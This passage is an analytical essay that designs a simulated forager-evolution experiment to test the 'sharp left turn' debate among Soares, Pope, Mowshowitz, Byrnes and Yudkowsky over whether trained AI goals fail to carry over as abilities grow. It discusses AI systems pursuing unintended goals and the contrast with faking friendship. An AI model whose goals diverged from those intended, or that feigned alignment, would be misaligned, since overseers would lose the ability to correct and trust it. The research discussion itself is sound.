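The experimenter should date the onset in each replicate separately, because averaging the runs first can make sudden divergence look gradual. If the shortfall jumps by 0.8 in every run, but at dates spread evenly between generations 50 and 150, the average rises smoothly by 0.008 per generation over those 100 generations. The experimenter should report the median date and the spread, count runs with no onset as "later than the end", and keep populations that die out in the results.

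### A passing lag or a lasting gap

Some shortfalls close once selection has had time to act. How long that takes depends on how often useful mutations arise and how fast they spread. Suppose there are 1,000 foragers, one birth in 10,000 produces a genome that resists the drink, and this genome has a 5 per cent advantage. Such a mutant appears about once every ten generations, but has only about a 10 per cent chance of escaping early extinction, so the average wait for a successful one is 100 generations. It then needs roughly

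(2/s) × ln N = (2/0.05) × ln 1,000 ≈ 276

generations to take over. An experimenter who stopped after 200 generations would probably report a lasting gap when there was only a lag of nearly 400. A safer plan is to calculate the expected lag beforehand and run for at least two or three times as long.

The shape of the curve can also help. If a shortfall closes by the same fraction in each period, three equally spaced readings a, b and c give its final value:

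limit = (a × c − b²) / (a + c − 2b).

Readings of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 give a limit of 0, whereas 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 give a limit of 0.4. But extrapolation is a poor substitute for a longer run, because the estimate is very sensitive to error. If the last reading in the second series were 0.45 instead of 0.5, the limit would drop from 0.4 to 0.

A gap can also last because a new recipe replaces each one that selection catches up with. To test for this, the experimenter can copy the world late in the run and block all new recipes in one copy. If the gap closes in that copy but persists in the other, it consists of a series of lags. If it persists in both, selection may lack the mutations to close it, for example because a single weight determines the liking for both fruit and the drink.

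### Soares, Pope and their critics

The dispute over human evolution and AI is partly about which of these patterns humans fit. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argues that an AI system may take a "sharp left turn", in which its abilities suddenly begin to work far outside the situations it was trained in but its intended goals fail to carry over.

The central analogy is with our ancestors, who ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not have done either for the sake of their genes. Modern humans understand genetic fitness, but they still eat for pleasure, and they invented condoms. To show how little people value fitness for its own sake, Soares asks in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes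 as effectively as possible.

Soares expects systems to become more capable without reliably acquiring the goals their trainers intended. Many different kinds of training develop the same accurate ways of thinking, but nothing comparable moves a system's goals towards the intended ones.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that human abilities rose sharply once culture could preserve what individuals learned. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Pope estimates that a human brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one small change to the genome. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. AI developers don't discard nearly everything a system has learned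 after each small adjustment to its design, so Pope sees no similar supply of lost learning that AI could suddenly start to use.

Pope also argues that our ancestors and modern people are the results of two different training runs, because they grew up in different conditions. Humans are therefore not a case of one trained system behaving differently in a new environment. To reproduce the human case for the same reasons, developers would have to create an inner learner whose reward leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised.

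Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, considers these conditions unnecessarily strict. An inner learner could be dangerous even if no one created it deliberately, and it would only need to be better than the outer process at the relevant tasks, not billions of times more powerful. It also wouldn't have to be free of supervision. Reproductive success has always constrained culture, and did so more effectively when culture changed slowly. Celibate monastic movements, for example, limited their own size.

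Mowshowitz also imagines a world in which civilisation developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He argues that observing that world would surely make us less worried about AI, so observing ours should make us more worried. Pope replies that human history is evidence for a general tendency only if it would have been less likely without one. Pope thinks the way evolution discards learning made the human outcome almost inevitable, whether or not other training processes share the tendency. Mowshowitz's argument shows that the human case could be evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the outcome was under each explanation, which neither writer has measured.

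Another critic of Pope's essay doubts its historical account. Animals could already pass on what they learned, through means such as imitation and parental teaching, so the critic argues that it would be surprising if evolution had left such a large benefit unused. The decisive event may instead have been the start of cultural evolution as a second search process, or even one lucky invention. Until someone knows which, the critic argues, no one can use the human case to rule out sudden changes in AI.

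In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training but thinks Pope's account is incomplete. Cultural progress requires people to pass on ideas, select the better ones, and build on them indefinitely. Pope concentrates on the first step, but Byrnes thinks the whole cycle keeps creating options that the original rewards were never tested on.

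### What each argument predicts for the foragers

None of these writers made predictions about a simulation like this one, so the following are inferences from their arguments.

Pope's account implies that abilities should jump when copying starts to accumulate, but not if parents pass learned behaviour to their children from the beginning. Testing this requires an additional arm with this Lamarckian inheritance. If a large shortfall appeared in 18 of 20 runs with accumulating copying but only 3 of 20 Lamarckian runs, that would support Pope's view that the human outcome came from a specific history. If it appeared in 17 of the Lamarckian runs instead, a more general explanation would be more likely.

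Another experiment can test the claim that ancestors and modern people are two training runs. The experimenter raises foragers on the old plain, moves them as adults to a plain with the drink, and compares them with foragers that grew up there. If the moved adults keep gathering fruit until they have had time to learn about the drink, new learning caused the switch, as Pope's description implies. This result is almost guaranteed for foragers with simple policies, because they can't know that an untasted drink is sweet. The test becomes informative with agents that can plan and predict what they would enjoy.

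Soares and Pope would probably disagree most about the direct-reward arm. Adults in this arm would have learned from a reward for reproduction, but they might still have picked up shortcuts, such as searching for sweet things. Soares's argument suggests that these shortcuts would often fail once the adults were moved and their options changed. Pope expects the methods that give AI systems their goals to keep working through many gains in ability. The experimenter could move these adults to a series of plains, each less like the old one than the last, and record where they begin to have fewer children.

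If Mowshowitz's argument is right, the shortfall should grow as recipes change faster relative to the foragers' lifespan. The experimenter could test this by allowing one new recipe every ten generations, one per generation, or ten per generation. A shortfall at ten per generation would show that divergence doesn't require a ratio of billions. It wouldn't refute Pope, whose conditions are for a repeat of the human case by the same mechanism, not for every way goals can go wrong.

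If a lucky invention started everything, the onset dates should be widely scattered. An invention with a 2 per cent chance of appearing in each generation takes an average of 50 generations to appear, with a standard deviation almost as large. If onset depends instead on how much information foragers can pass on, the dates should cluster soon after that amount passes some level. There may also be a threshold in how often foragers copy. If each user of a recipe passes it to an average of 0.9 others, one inventor leads to about ten users in total, and at 0.99 to about 100. Above 1, the recipe can spread through the whole population, so a small improvement in copying could have a very large effect.

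The comparison relevant to Byrnes's argument is between foragers that keep the sweetest recipes and foragers that keep recipes at random. Both groups can pass on the same number of recipes, but only the first selects among them. If the shortfall is much larger in the first group, the ability to pass on information is not enough to explain it.

### What the foragers leave open about AI training

Even a clear result would apply first to agents shaped by selection on small genomes. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky contrast such selection with gradient descent, the usual way of training AI. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and selection can add only a few bits to it per generation. Gradient descent calculates an adjustment to each of billions or trillions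 of parameters for every batch of data. They think selection therefore favours simple solutions much more strongly, and that it made people genuinely friendly, for example, because a complete guide to faking friendship would not fit in the genes.

Soares and Yudkowsky also doubt that rerunning evolution from jellyfish would produce human values, and they expect even less similarity if gradient descent replaced selection. A forager with one inherited number is a more extreme case than a human. The experimenter could test whether the results change as the genome grows, but the experiment would still use selection rather than gradient descent.

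AI developers also choose rewards with some foresight. Byrnes proposes a closer comparison, in which an imaginary designer called Ev writes the rewards for early humans by hand, tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, and then leaves. Ev returns today to find ice cream, video games and birth control. An experimenter could take Ev's place by writing the foragers' reward, adjusting it on the old plain until they reproduce well, and then letting them invent recipes. Unlike Ev, who was away for 100,000 years, developers can inspect a system and correct it as it runs. A further version could allow such corrections every few generations and measure how much of the shortfall they prevent.

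The hardest part of Soares's argument to test is the claim that humans came to understand genetic fitness and still didn't adopt it as a goal. Foragers that only learn which actions taste sweet have no concept of offspring, so they can't adopt or reject reproduction as a goal. Testing the claim would require agents that can work out what they were selected for, and a comparison of what they pursued before and after working it out.
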